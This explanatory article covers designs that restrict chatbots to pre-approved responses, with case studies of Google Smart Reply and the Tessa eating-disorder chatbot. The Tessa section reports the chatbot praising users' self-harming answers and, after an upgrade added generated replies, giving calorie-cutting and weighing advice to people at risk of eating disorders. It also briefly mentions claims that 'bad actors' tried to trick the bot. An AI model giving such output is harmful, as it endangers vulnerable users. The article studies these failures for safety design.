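# Restricting AI models to reviewed responses as a safety strategy

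## What it means to restrict a model to reviewed responses

Restricting an AI model to reviewed responses means that people approve every message the system can send before the system goes into use, and the model only chooses among them. The *response set* is the finite list of approved responses, templates or actions. The *selector* is the component, today often a language model, that reads the input and picks an item from the list. Most current chatbots instead use *open generation*, in which a model composes its output word by word, with no fixed list of permitted outputs.

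Developers restrict models to reviewed responses mainly where a wrong sentence can hurt someone, as in medicine or mental health. Scripted chatbots, an earlier form of this restriction, delivered psychotherapy exercises for years before generative ones arrived, according to Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines generative AI partly by its "non-scripted outputs" and exempts tools that only provide scripted output from its rules on mental health chatbots. Violations of those rules carry fines of up to $2,500 each.

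### How a language model composes text

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the phrase "so long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and repeats the process with new probabilities, without using a stored answer at any step.

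The same question can therefore get different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows one model continuing "Once upon a time" under different settings. When the software always picks the most likely word, the story opens on a young girl in a small village. When it can also pick less likely words, rivers run backwards and fish learn to fly.

Engineers can restrict such a model in several ways. The weakest is to put the list in the instructions and tell the model to answer only from it, because the model can still generate other text. A firmer way is to have the model output the number of an item and let ordinary software print the stored text. Engineers can also block every token (a word or part of a word) that would lead off the list, a technique called *constrained decoding*. Suppose that only "the" and "your" could continue an approved response. The software sets the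 probability of every other token to zero and rescales these two, so "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and "your" from 0.15 to 0.31. In general, a permitted token with probability *p* gets *p*/*Z*, where *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Because the software repeats this at every step, the model can complete only responses on the list.

The size of the list is no longer much of a technical obstacle. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) describes a method that handles 100,000 items. One of the small models used in the paper has a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens, so without blocking there are roughly 10²⁵⁹ possible strings of 50 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to read in advance.

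### From buttons to filters

Designs differ in how much freedom they leave the software. The strictest is a fixed script with buttons, in which developers or subject experts write every possible reply. *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention* compares this design to an interactive flowchart. NBSchat, which explains newborn screening results to parents of children with sickle cell trait, works this way. Parents choose from a menu and read the text behind each option, so the software doesn't have to interpret their questions. In *A Chatbot to Meet Parents’ Information Needs for Sickle Cell Trait*, NBSchat's developers report that parents liked the menu and that some were unsure what to ask without it.

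Other systems let the user type freely but still reply only with fixed answers. Software called a selector, rather than the user, chooses the answer that best fits what the user typed. Older selectors match keywords, while current ones often use a language model.

A *template* is a reviewed response that may contain slots, such as a date or an account balance, which the software fills at the time of use. How much freedom this adds depends on the slot, and one that accepts free text allows the model to generate unreviewed wording again. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, has had to decide when a filled-in template counts as a new message. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a firm that has filed a template need not file later versions that change only statistics, other non-narrative information or a few kinds of factual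 text.

A *hybrid system* uses reviewed responses for some inputs and open generation for others. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe an assistant that passed supportive, lower-risk conversation to ChatGPT. When it detected talk of suicide or self-harm, it instead sent fixed messages pointing to crisis lines. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Surgical Care*, a review, finds that hybrids predominate in surgery, but it uses the term differently, for systems that combine structured dialogue with software for understanding language. Some of those systems may only match free text to fixed answers.

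The loosest design that still has safeguards is open generation with filters, in which the model composes every reply and other software screens it before the user sees it. Clare R, a therapy chatbot in the mental health review, runs a separate model over inputs and outputs and deliberately flags too much. People then check the flagged material. Some developers limit the model's sources, but the model still writes sentences that nobody has read. The rheumatology chatbots in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, for example, had only German clinical guidelines as their knowledge base.

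A filter strict enough to reject all but 200 of those 10²⁵⁹ strings would be equivalent to a 200-item response list. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) separates negative constraints, which exclude unsafe outputs, from positive ones, which hold outputs to a standard. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. When a filter misses an unsafe output, the user receives a sentence that no person has ever seen, whereas a selector's mistake is to give an approved response to the wrong question.

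### A pharmacy line with 200 answers

A pharmacy might answer customers' text messages by having a language model pick from 200 answers that its pharmacists have approved. One of these is "Yes, you can take both together." That answer is right for most adults who ask about paracetamol and ibuprofen, but giving it to someone who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin, a blood thinner, could lead to a serious bleed.

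A *content error* is a response that is false or harmful regardless of the input. If one of the 200 answers gave the wrong maximum dose of paracetamol, a pharmacist could catch the error by reading that answer alone. A *selection error* is a response that is sound in itself but wrong for the input it was given to. Answer 37 is a selection error when sent to the warfarin customer, and a pharmacist could not catch it by reading the answer alone.

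Suppose customers ask 500 kinds of question and the model can give 200 answers. Reviewing the answers alone takes 200 checks, while reviewing each kind of question with each answer takes 500 × 200, or 100,000. At a minute per check, one pharmacist could review the answers in an afternoon but would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, to review the pairings.

The pharmacy could try to reduce the number of pairings it must review by setting aside answers that seem harmless anywhere, but there are fewer of these than one might hope. Even "We close at six" is a bad reply to someone reporting an overdose. It could instead fix one answer for each kind of question and review only those 500 pairings. The risk then moves to the sorting, since the selector must still match each customer's wording to the right kind of question. Or it could write answers that state their subject. A customer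 who asks about warfarin and receives "Yes, you can take paracetamol and ibuprofen together" at least has a chance to notice the mistake. This requires more answers, since 100 medicines make 4,950 pairs. One template with slots for the two names could replace them all, but somebody would still have to check 4,950 claims.

Xu and Bouyarmane's experiments suggest how often the sorting fails. The researchers had language models assign bank customers' questions to a fixed list of categories, with and without constrained decoding. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, named a category on the list only 6.6% of the time when simply asked to. Constrained decoding raised that to 100%, but the category was right for only 24.8% of questions. With constrained decoding and no reasoning step beforehand, the larger Qwen3-8B was right 57% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 81%. These are all small open models, and today's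 leading models would presumably do better. Constrained decoding guarantees that the output is on the list, but whether it is the right item still depends on the model.

*Coverage* is the share of real inputs for which the response set contains a suitable response. If 1,000 customers write in and the 200 answers suit 850 of them, coverage is 85%. For the other 150, the result depends on the *fallback*, which is what the system does when no response fits. It may say so, ask again or pass the customer to a person. Under constrained decoding, if the list contains no item for "none of these", the selector must return one of the 200 answers even when none fits, so every gap in coverage becomes a selection error. TeaBot, another of the therapy chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, avoids this by abstaining when its classifier's confidence is low. California will regulate the handover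 to a person from January 1, 2027. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses will have to try to reach a human agent within 15 minutes or call the customer back.

*Worst-case harm* is the greatest harm the system could do across all inputs and all choices its selector could make. For a single exchange on the pharmacy line, this is the harm from the worst of the 100,000 pairings, even if the selector is very unlikely to choose it. Theorists of confined AI have tried to put a formal limit on worst-case harm.

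### The claims for restriction and against it

The most common argument for restriction is that the system cannot confidently make things up, which the field calls hallucination. NBSchat's developers call scripting safer because they can ensure that parents receive only accurate, compassionate and culturally adapted information. *Self-initiated humour protocol*, a pilot study of a mental health chatbot that tells jokes, describes its rule-based software as "guaranteed to be non-toxic and non-hallucinating". Proponents add that a reviewer can read everything the system could send, which is impossible with open generation. They also argue that restriction limits the damage, because even a selector that fails completely, or that an attacker controls, can send only approved text.

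Critics say this approach leaves gaps. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of treatments for depression and anxiety, describes rule-based systems that fail on ambiguous or complex messages and depend on how detailed and up to date their stored text is. In the surgical review, chatbots identified symptoms with 98.5% accuracy but responded appropriately to only 79.0% of patients' queries.

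Users also find fixed replies stiff. The joke-telling chatbot could not hold an open-ended conversation, and several participants said they would prefer a language model. Feedback was more mixed for Suzy, a chatbot for people recovering from addiction. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* reports that participants liked the menus but wanted more direct referral to helplines and had trouble setting goals. The developers then added a language model, which eased several of these problems.

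Another objection is that review gives people false reassurance. A customer may trust a wrong answer more because a pharmacist approved its wording, and a pharmacy that approved 200 answers may assume it has also approved whatever the selector does with them. Olisaeloka and colleagues offer some support for this worry. They write that few studies of the older scripted chatbots made safety a primary outcome, largely because fixed content seemed to leave little room for harmful output.

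### What an auditor needs

Auditing a system means establishing afterwards what output each user received and who authorized it. An auditor needs a fixed version of whatever produced the output, a log of inputs and outputs, and the name of the person who approved the output.

US brokerage firms already keep many of these records for their advertising. Under FINRA's rule, a qualified principal of the firm must approve in advance most messages that go to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm keeps a copy, the dates of first and last use, the approver's name and the date of approval. FINRA advises that chatbot messages can fall into any of its categories, depending on who receives them and how many people do. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* treats standard chatbot replies that reach more than 25 retail investors a month as retail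 communications, the category that generally needs prior approval. An individual exchange would more likely count as correspondence, for which a firm needs review procedures but need not approve each message beforehand. A set of reviewed responses can easily meet the prior-approval requirement, but open generation fits only the rules for correspondence.

Generated text can still be audited. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the results. The developers of the rheumatology chatbots named their exact model version, a GPT-4o release of November 20, 2024, and stored the conversations. But unless a person approves each reply before it is sent, no reviewer will have read it before the patient does.

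Logging will become a legal duty for some AI systems in the European Union. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for these rules to apply to that group, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned.

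Fixing the version matters for restricted systems too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that a language model's output may change with the wording of the prompt or with an update, and a selector built on such a model has the same weakness. An update could change which of the pharmacy's 200 answers customers receive, even if the answers themselves stay the same. The pharmacy's auditor would need version numbers for both the selector and the answers, and a log of each question and the answer chosen. The pharmacist's approval of answer 37 would also have to record which questions that answer is meant for.

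## How Google Smart Reply chose email replies from a permitted list

Smart Reply was a Google feature that read an incoming email and offered the user three short replies to choose from. Google released it in November 2015 in its email app Inbox. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), written by the people who built the feature, is the clearest published account of the engineering. Gmail has since moved to replies written by a language model, but the paper still explains, in more detail than most companies give, how to compile a set of responses and restrict a neural network to it.

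The Smart Reply project began with a count of several million pairs of emails and replies, in which about a quarter of the replies were no more than 20 tokens long. People were typing many of these on phones, where even a short reply is a nuisance to type.

### Why Google did not let the model write freely

The network at the core of Smart Reply could compose its own replies. But Google had trained it on real email, so it rated replies that people often write as most likely, and some of those are unfit to suggest to a stranger. Kannan and colleagues give the examples "your the best!", which is misspelled, "thanks hon!", which is too familiar, "yup, got it thx", which is too informal, and "Leave me alone", which is offensive.

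The engineers considered limiting the network's vocabulary. That would have dealt with swearing and spelling mistakes, but a word filter can't catch every way of being offensive. For example, "Leave me alone" contains no word that anyone would ban. The engineers instead compiled a set of acceptable replies, called *R*, and had the network pick the best one.

### From an incoming email to three suggestions

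Each email first went to a small neural network that decided whether to suggest replies. It used the words of the message and signals such as whether the sender was in the user's address book. It was meant to screen out newsletters, which needed no reply, and open-ended questions or sensitive topics, which needed more than a short one. Smart Reply offered suggestions for about 11% of messages and showed nothing for the rest. The network estimated whether the user would answer from a phone, not whether *R* contained a suitable answer, so an email could pass this test and still get three poor suggestions.

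If the email passed, a second and larger network scored possible replies. This was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time. For an original message *o* and a reply *r* made up of the words *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, the score was the probability of the reply given the message:

*P*(*r*|*o*) = *P*(*r*₁|*o*) × *P*(*r*₂|*o*, *r*₁) × … × *P*(*r*ₘ|*o*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ₋₁)

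Today's language models write using this same next-word prediction, but Smart Reply used it to rate existing sentences. In a test on emails whose real reply was in *R*, the network ranked that reply among its top ten 48% of the time, compared with 32% when replies were ranked by popularity alone.

The last step chose which three replies to show. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the highest-scoring replies were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can", "Yes, I can be there" and other ways of agreeing, so the software allowed only one reply from each group with similar meanings. The network also gave refusals low scores, perhaps because people prefer to refuse less directly. If the leading suggestions included a yes but no refusal, the software searched again among the negative replies and put the best one in third place. The user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't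 be able to make it tomorrow". When the engineers switched off this last step, the share of suggestions that users clicked fell by about 7.5%.

### How Google built the list

Google's privacy rules barred the engineers from reading users' mail. They could see only statistics on anonymized sentences that many different people had written. They started with the few million most frequent sentences and used a grammar parser to strip out minor variations, so that "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as the same message.

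The engineers next grouped the sentences by meaning. They defined about 100 groups by hand, including "thanks", "sounds good" and "i love you", and gave each three to five examples. Software then linked every sentence to the short word sequences it contained and passed the labels along the links. A sentence that shared "thank you" with a labeled example would tend to pick up the label "thanks". To find meanings the engineers had missed, the software drew 100 unlabeled sentences at random, treated each as a possible new group and ran the process again. It repeated this until no new groups appeared, which produced up to five times as many groups as the engineers had started with.

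Human raters then checked the sentences that best fitted each group. A rater saw a sentence, the name of its group and a few other members, and answered whether the sentence belonged there. As the paper describes the process, nobody asked the raters whether a reply was polite or which emails it would suit, so a rude sentence could have passed if it was grouped with others that had the same meaning.

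Later papers describe a more thorough review than the 2016 paper does. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), another Google paper, calls *R* a "relatively small human-curated whitelist", and *EnronSR* (Shay, Davidson and Grinberg, 2024) describes several manual steps to ensure that replies were appropriate. Google may have made checks that the 2016 paper leaves out. *I Can’t Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft study of email suggestions, objects that Google asked for "high quality" replies without explaining what values defined quality or how it chose those values.

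A list built from common sentences can include some that make no sense as replies. According to 9to5Google, engineers testing the prototype noticed that it had identified "Sent from my iPhone" as a popular response, and they fixed this before any user saw it. Anyone who read through the list could have spotted the mistake, as with the wrong paracetamol dose on the pharmacy line.

The list was short enough for one person to read. It had about 20,000 possible replies around the time of launch, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 17*, so reading it at one reply a minute would take about 330 hours. Reviewing the pairings of replies with emails was impossible because the system handled hundreds of millions of messages a day and the engineers could not read them.

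### Searching the list with a trie

Scoring every reply in *R* would have taken too long. With 20,000 replies of up to ten words, the network might have to run 200,000 times for each email. The engineers arranged the list as a *trie*, or prefix tree, in which replies that start with the same words share a branch until they differ. For example, "I can do Tuesday" and "I can do Wednesday" share the branch "I", "can", "do" and split at the last word, while "Either day works" and "Sounds good" each have their own branch.

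A *beam search* moves through the trie from left to right, keeping only the most probable beginnings of replies at each word. The number it keeps is the beam size. Suppose a colleague asks, "Can you meet on Tuesday or Wednesday?", and the beam size is two. The search might go as follows, with invented probabilities.

| Word | Beginnings in the trie and their probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I" 0.40; "Sounds" 0.20; "Either" 0.15 | "I"; "Sounds" |
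| 2 | "I can" 0.20; "Sounds good" 0.12 | both |
| 3 | "I can do" 0.12; "Sounds good" 0.12 (complete) | both |
| 4 | "Sounds good" 0.12; "I can do Tuesday" 0.06; "I can do Wednesday" 0.048 | "Sounds good"; "I can do Tuesday" |

Each figure is the previous one multiplied by the probability of the next word, so "I can" gets 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The network might also have given a probability of 0.15 to "How", the first word of "How about Thursday?", but constrained decoding drops it immediately because no reply on the list begins with "How".

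The search in this example returns "Sounds good", which doesn't fit a question with two options. Suppose the network would have given "day" a probability of 0.90 after "Either", and "works" a probability of 0.95 after "Either day". "Either day works" would then have had the highest score, 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.128, but the search had already discarded it because its first word scored too low. With a beam size of three, the search would have kept it.

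Kannan and colleagues found that the search picked the same best reply as scoring the whole list 93% of the time at a beam size of 16, and 99% of the time at 128. With a beam size of 16 and ten-word replies, the network runs at most about 160 times instead of 200,000. When the search misses the best reply, it still returns one from the list, so the shortcut reduces accuracy somewhat without weakening the restriction.

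Google soon found a faster method that needed no trie, described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017). The software turned every reply in *R* into a vector, a list of numbers, and stored it in advance. When an email arrived, the software turned it into a vector too and looked for the replies whose vectors had the highest dot product with it. This took about 1% of the time the LSTM had needed, and users clicked on suggestions slightly more often. The system could not leave the list because it only selected stored replies and never wrote new ones. A health service might match patients' questions to approved answers in the same way.

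### "I love you" and other wrong choices

An early prototype of Smart Reply suggested "I love you" in reply to almost any email. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the network had learned to predict likely replies, so when it had low confidence about an email, it suggested very common ones such as "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you".

The engineers adjusted the scores for how common each reply was overall. Suppose "I love you" makes up 1 in 50 of all replies and "I can do Tuesday" 1 in 1,000. For an email about a meeting, the network gives "I love you" a probability of 1/50 and "I can do Tuesday" 1/100, so "I love you" ranks higher. Dividing each probability by the reply's overall frequency gives 1 for "I love you" and 10 for "I can do Tuesday". Kannan and colleagues call Google's actual adjustment "light", so it was milder than this, but it worked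 in the same direction.

Smart Reply made a selection error when it suggested "I love you" for the wrong emails. The phrase is a good reply to some emails, and the engineers had made it one of their starting groups. "You don't want to respond that to your boss," a Google product director told the Wall Street Journal, according to 9to5Google.

The faster system then had the opposite problem and ranked specific replies above common ones. For the email "Did you manage to print the document?", it ranked "It's printed" and "I have printed it" above a plain yes or no. Henderson and colleagues added a bonus for common replies, which raised the rate at which users clicked on suggestions from 67% to 88% of the old system's rate. Further improvements to the training data and the model raised it to 104%. The same list could thus produce noticeably better or worse suggestions depending on how Google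 tuned the selector.

Users still complained after the obvious faults were gone. Price (2018), in *Gmail’s Smart Replies Are Going to Become Optional on Desktop*, reports criticism that the replies missed an email's tone or what the sender was asking. Robertson and colleagues interviewed 15 technology workers, who described problems with replies that were too cheerful, clashed with the mood of a message or assumed someone's gender. One said emails about illness or tragedy were especially hard to answer.

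Smart Reply never sent anything itself, which was a safeguard against unsuitable suggestions. The user tapped a suggestion, edited it if necessary and then tapped send. Kannan and colleagues thought it might help to offer suggestions slightly too often, because an unused one did little harm. The safeguard depended on the user paying attention, though, and one of Robertson and colleagues' interviewees expected that many people would accept the default.

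### Replies too rare for the list

The engineers also sampled 10 million short replies, perhaps ten tokens or fewer, and found that more than 40% occurred only once. A list built from frequent sentences cannot include these replies, and Google's privacy rules would have excluded them anyway. Some were presumably unusual wordings of common messages, which a standard reply could replace with little loss, but others must have contained details that mattered only to the two people writing.

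Even the common replies were varied. Smart Reply suggested about 12,900 different replies a day, which fell into 376 groups by meaning, and users chose 4,115 of those replies. Kannan and colleagues concluded that five or ten canned responses would be far too few, and that email would need a list that kept growing.

In 2016, Smart Reply assisted with 10% of all replies that Inbox users sent from phones. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) puts the figure at about 12% by May 2017, when Google brought the system to Gmail. These numbers measure how often people used the suggestions, not how many emails the list could answer, since people may type their own answer even when a suggestion fits. They show that a fixed list was useful for a fair number of emails, but that people wrote most replies without it.

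### What Gmail uses now

Smart Compose, which finishes users' sentences as they type, was Google's first large move away from the permitted list. Chen and colleagues describe its suggestions as more open-ended and more sensitive to context than Smart Reply's. In testing, the model followed a sentence about meeting an investor with "Did you want to meet him", and one about meeting a nurse with "Did you want to meet her". Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. With a finite list, reviewers could have rewritten the offending suggestions and kept the harmless ones.

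Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) later introduced replies generated by Gemini, its language model, for certain paid plans, explaining that users sometimes wanted to say more than "Sounds good to me!" In March 2025, Google (2025) extended them to its Business and Enterprise plans. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced Suggested Replies, "an update to Smart Replies", which draft an answer in the user's style. They work only in English, and people without a paid plan can use them only in the United States, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. A separate tool, Help me write, drafts whole emails from a prompt. On November 10, 2026, Google (2026) began extending it to all adult users of Workspace, its service for businesses and schools, with the tool on by default.

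The new replies can answer emails that the old list could not. Google gives the example of an aunt asking whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. For users on eligible paid plans, a suggestion can also include details that no list of common sentences could contain, such as flight times or hotel booking codes from earlier emails.

Some independent evidence suggests that generated replies sound more like what people write than replies chosen from a list do. In May 2022, Shay and colleagues set up 150 Gmail accounts and re-sent thousands of old emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, to see what Smart Reply would suggest. Its suggestions differed from the employees' real answers in length, sentiment and meaning. Replies from GPT-3, an early large language model, were closer to the real answers, but the researchers note that there was no guarantee they would be good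 or safe.

In exchange, Google gave up the ability to read the replies in advance. A suggestion can now contain a factual error, such as the wrong flight time, and Google warns on its help page that Gemini features "may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information". Users can open a list of the emails that a personalized suggestion drew on, and they still decide whether to send it. But that decision now takes more work, because a careful user who could check "Sure, I'll be there" at a glance has to look up a flight time in the airline's email.

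## Tessa, a scripted eating-disorder chatbot that was given generated answers

Tessa was a chatbot that led young women at risk of an eating disorder through a short course of prewritten conversations. Psychologists at several US universities wrote the course, and a company called X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran the software. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, helped pay for the research and put the chatbot on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added generated answers to Tessa. In May 2023 NEDA withdrew the chatbot because Tessa was giving users dieting advice.

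Unlike Smart Reply's suggestions, which users could decline to send, Tessa's replies went straight to people who were already unhappy with their bodies.

### Eight scripted conversations

The course, Body Positive, adapted an older online program called Student Bodies, which used techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. Student Bodies worked better when a person guided the participants, but this required trained moderators to spend more than 45 minutes with participants, according to the medical news site MDedge. The researchers hoped that a chatbot could provide some of the same encouragement cheaply enough to reach far more people.

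*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa worked. Users went through an introduction and then eight sessions, always in the same order, on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. Tessa sent a message or two, asked an open question, waited for the user to type something and then sent the next prewritten message.

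Tessa's selector consisted of two pieces of software that could change its next reply. One responded to certain keywords by starting modules from X2AI's wider platform, including one for crises and one for swearing. The other, a classifier, labeled the tone of a user's message as positive, negative or unsure, so the script could include a different reply for each. At many points, though, the script had only one reply, which every user received.

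### Praise for the wrong answer

Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people used the chatbot and typed 52,129 comments. The researchers read the transcripts to find faulty replies.

Tessa asked users to name a few things that made them feel good about themselves. One user answered that they hated their appearance and personality, that their family disliked them, and that they had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When asked when they had felt best about their body, a user wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa said it was awesome that the user could remember feeling confident and added, "let's keep working on making you feel this good more often." When asked for a small healthy eating goal, a user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for "doing this hard work".

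The psychologists had written each of the three replies for the answer they expected, and had approved them all. Telling a user that she has great qualities makes sense if she has just listed her sense of humor and her friends. Anyone checking the script would have seen a sensible question followed by a kind reply, without the user's answer that would come between them.

The wording made this worse because phrases such as "this good" and "this hard work" take their meaning from whatever the user has just typed, so an approved sentence can take on a meaning that nobody has reviewed. After the comment about visible bones, one such sentence became an offer to help the user feel that way again.

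These selection errors occurred because the script had no suitable reply to a user who answered with self-hatred, so Tessa gave praise by default.

Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, blame the tone classifier instead. They argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based and cite the "great qualities" reply as evidence. The example doesn't support their argument very well. Chan and colleagues describe that reply as a single standard response, so a chatbot without AI would have made the same mistake. Chan and colleagues used the classifier to repair the reply.

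In other cases a suitable reply existed, but the software failed to select it. Tessa asked users to post an unretouched photo of themselves, and when some wrote "No, sorry", the classifier classified this as a yes and the chatbot replied "Great!" The crisis module also reacted to harmless messages. A user who had been asked to think about negative conversations wrote, "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations", and the words "hurting myself" triggered a question about suicidal thoughts. The user said no, but the exchange looped for ten more lines until the user typed "I broke the bot" and left for good.

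Tessa had a poor fallback for questions it couldn't answer. The chatbot invited users to commit to "NO FAT TALK" for a month, and when one user asked what that meant, it replied that it might eventually have an answer.

### Repairs, and what the reading cost

The researchers' main fix was to remove most of the praise. They replaced "Great!" and "Wonderful!" with neutral sentences that would do less damage after a bad answer. Where they could foresee a negative answer, they wrote a separate reply for it. If a user could think of nothing good about herself, Tessa now replied that it can be hard to remember one's good qualities and suggested that she consider what someone who knew her well might say.

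They also switched off keywords unrelated to the course, such as "change the subject", which had been taking people out of their sessions. They kept the crisis module despite its false alarms because it might detect a real emergency.

After the repair, a user who typed "Don't eat" would be thanked for taking the time to think about the question. Chan and colleagues admit that this neutral reply no longer praises the plan but still does nothing about it. A counselor would have stopped to ask the user about it. The change reduced the worst-case harm of the reply, but did not make it a good answer for the people who most needed one.

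The work took little time by the standards of medical software. Seven of the paper's authors, who included mental health professionals and psychology students, divided up the transcripts each month for six months. Each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less, for a total of at most 60 hours. They spent about a minute and a half per user, compared with the 45 minutes or more that human moderators had spent. They also spent less than two seconds per line, so they must have been skimming. The 60 hours exclude eight one-hour meetings and the time spent writing and installing the repairs.

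After March 10, 2020, when the team had already made many of its changes, the reviewers went through another 26,305 lines of user comments. They found only several minor errors and thought none had spoiled anyone's experience. This is encouraging, but the reviewers were judging a chatbot they had just repaired themselves. They used no fixed standard for what counted as an error, and a bland reply to "Don't eat" might well have passed as error-free. They also never checked how often two reviewers agreed, or measured whether the earlier replies had hurt users or whether the new ones helped them.

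The repairs sometimes caused new problems. In January 2020 the team added a reminder for people who had not entered their study number, and after that some users could not stop the chatbot from messaging them. One typed "STOP", "GO AWAY" and "NO MORE MESSAGES" and still got another reminder. Chan and colleagues concluded that someone should keep reading transcripts even after a chatbot is finished, because any later change could introduce new faults.

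### Whether the scripted course worked

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomized trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, with an average age of 21. The trial assigned them to either the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months.

The main result was a small reduction in worries about weight and body shape. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary), was −0.20 at three months and −0.19 at six. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average woman in the chatbot group did better than about 58% of the women on the waiting list. Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell further in the chatbot group at three months (*d* = −0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six. The chatbot made no detectable difference to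 depression, anxiety or how far women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group at three months and 2.13 times as high at six months, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.26 to 3.59. For example, if 80% of the waiting-list group stayed well, their odds would be 4 to 1. Multiplying by 2.13 gives the chatbot group odds of about 8.5 to 1, or 89% staying well.

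A waiting list is a weak comparison because some of the benefit may come from getting any attention. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's board and research council, told MDedge that the design was "very preliminary" for this reason. Even so, few chatbots of the time had this much evidence, and all of the evidence for Tessa concerned the scripted version.

### The upgrade

Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, later said the company had changed Tessa in 2022 as part of a "systems upgrade". According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI to write new replies. Tessa still offered the eight sessions, but a user who asked a question could now receive an answer that no psychologist had seen.

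Few people noticed until the spring of 2023, when NEDA announced that it was closing its telephone and text helpline and promoted Tessa as a resource. The news coverage led many people to try the chatbot. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder. She began by asking how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and it soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. It also recommended that she count calories and weigh herself, and according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, it suggested where to buy calipers to measure her body fat.

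Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specializes in eating disorders, also tried the chatbot and got the same weight-loss target. *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (Wall Street Journal, 2023) cites doctors who said such advice could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. A general-purpose health chatbot that gave Maxwell this advice would have made a selection error. On NEDA's website it was closer to a content error, because a specialist reviewing the advice for that site would have rejected it as an answer to any question.

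Cass had put safeguards on the new feature. In The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Rauws said that the answers drew only on authoritative sources and carried disclaimers, and that the chatbot had recommended seeing a healthcare provider about weight loss. These safeguards don't address what went wrong. A reputable source on dieting may well recommend a modest calorie deficit, so restricting the sources could not keep that advice from Tessa's users.

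NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, 2023, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

### Who knew

NEDA's staff had believed this could not happen. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that a vice president had assured reporters that Tessa "can't go off script". When Maxwell first posted her account, the same vice president called it "a flat out lie", then apologized once the screenshots appeared. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, had also said that it "can't go off the rails", in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. That had been true of the chatbot her team built, but by the time the story aired, the generated answers had been in place for months and she was no longer involved in development.

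NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, first blamed outsiders, telling VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% and that "bad actors" had been trying to trick the chatbot. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she insisted that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how a "closed system" had produced such content. But even a successful attack on a closed system can only produce approved sentences. If Tessa gave calorie targets that its authors had never written, either someone had added them to the script or the chatbot was no longer closed.

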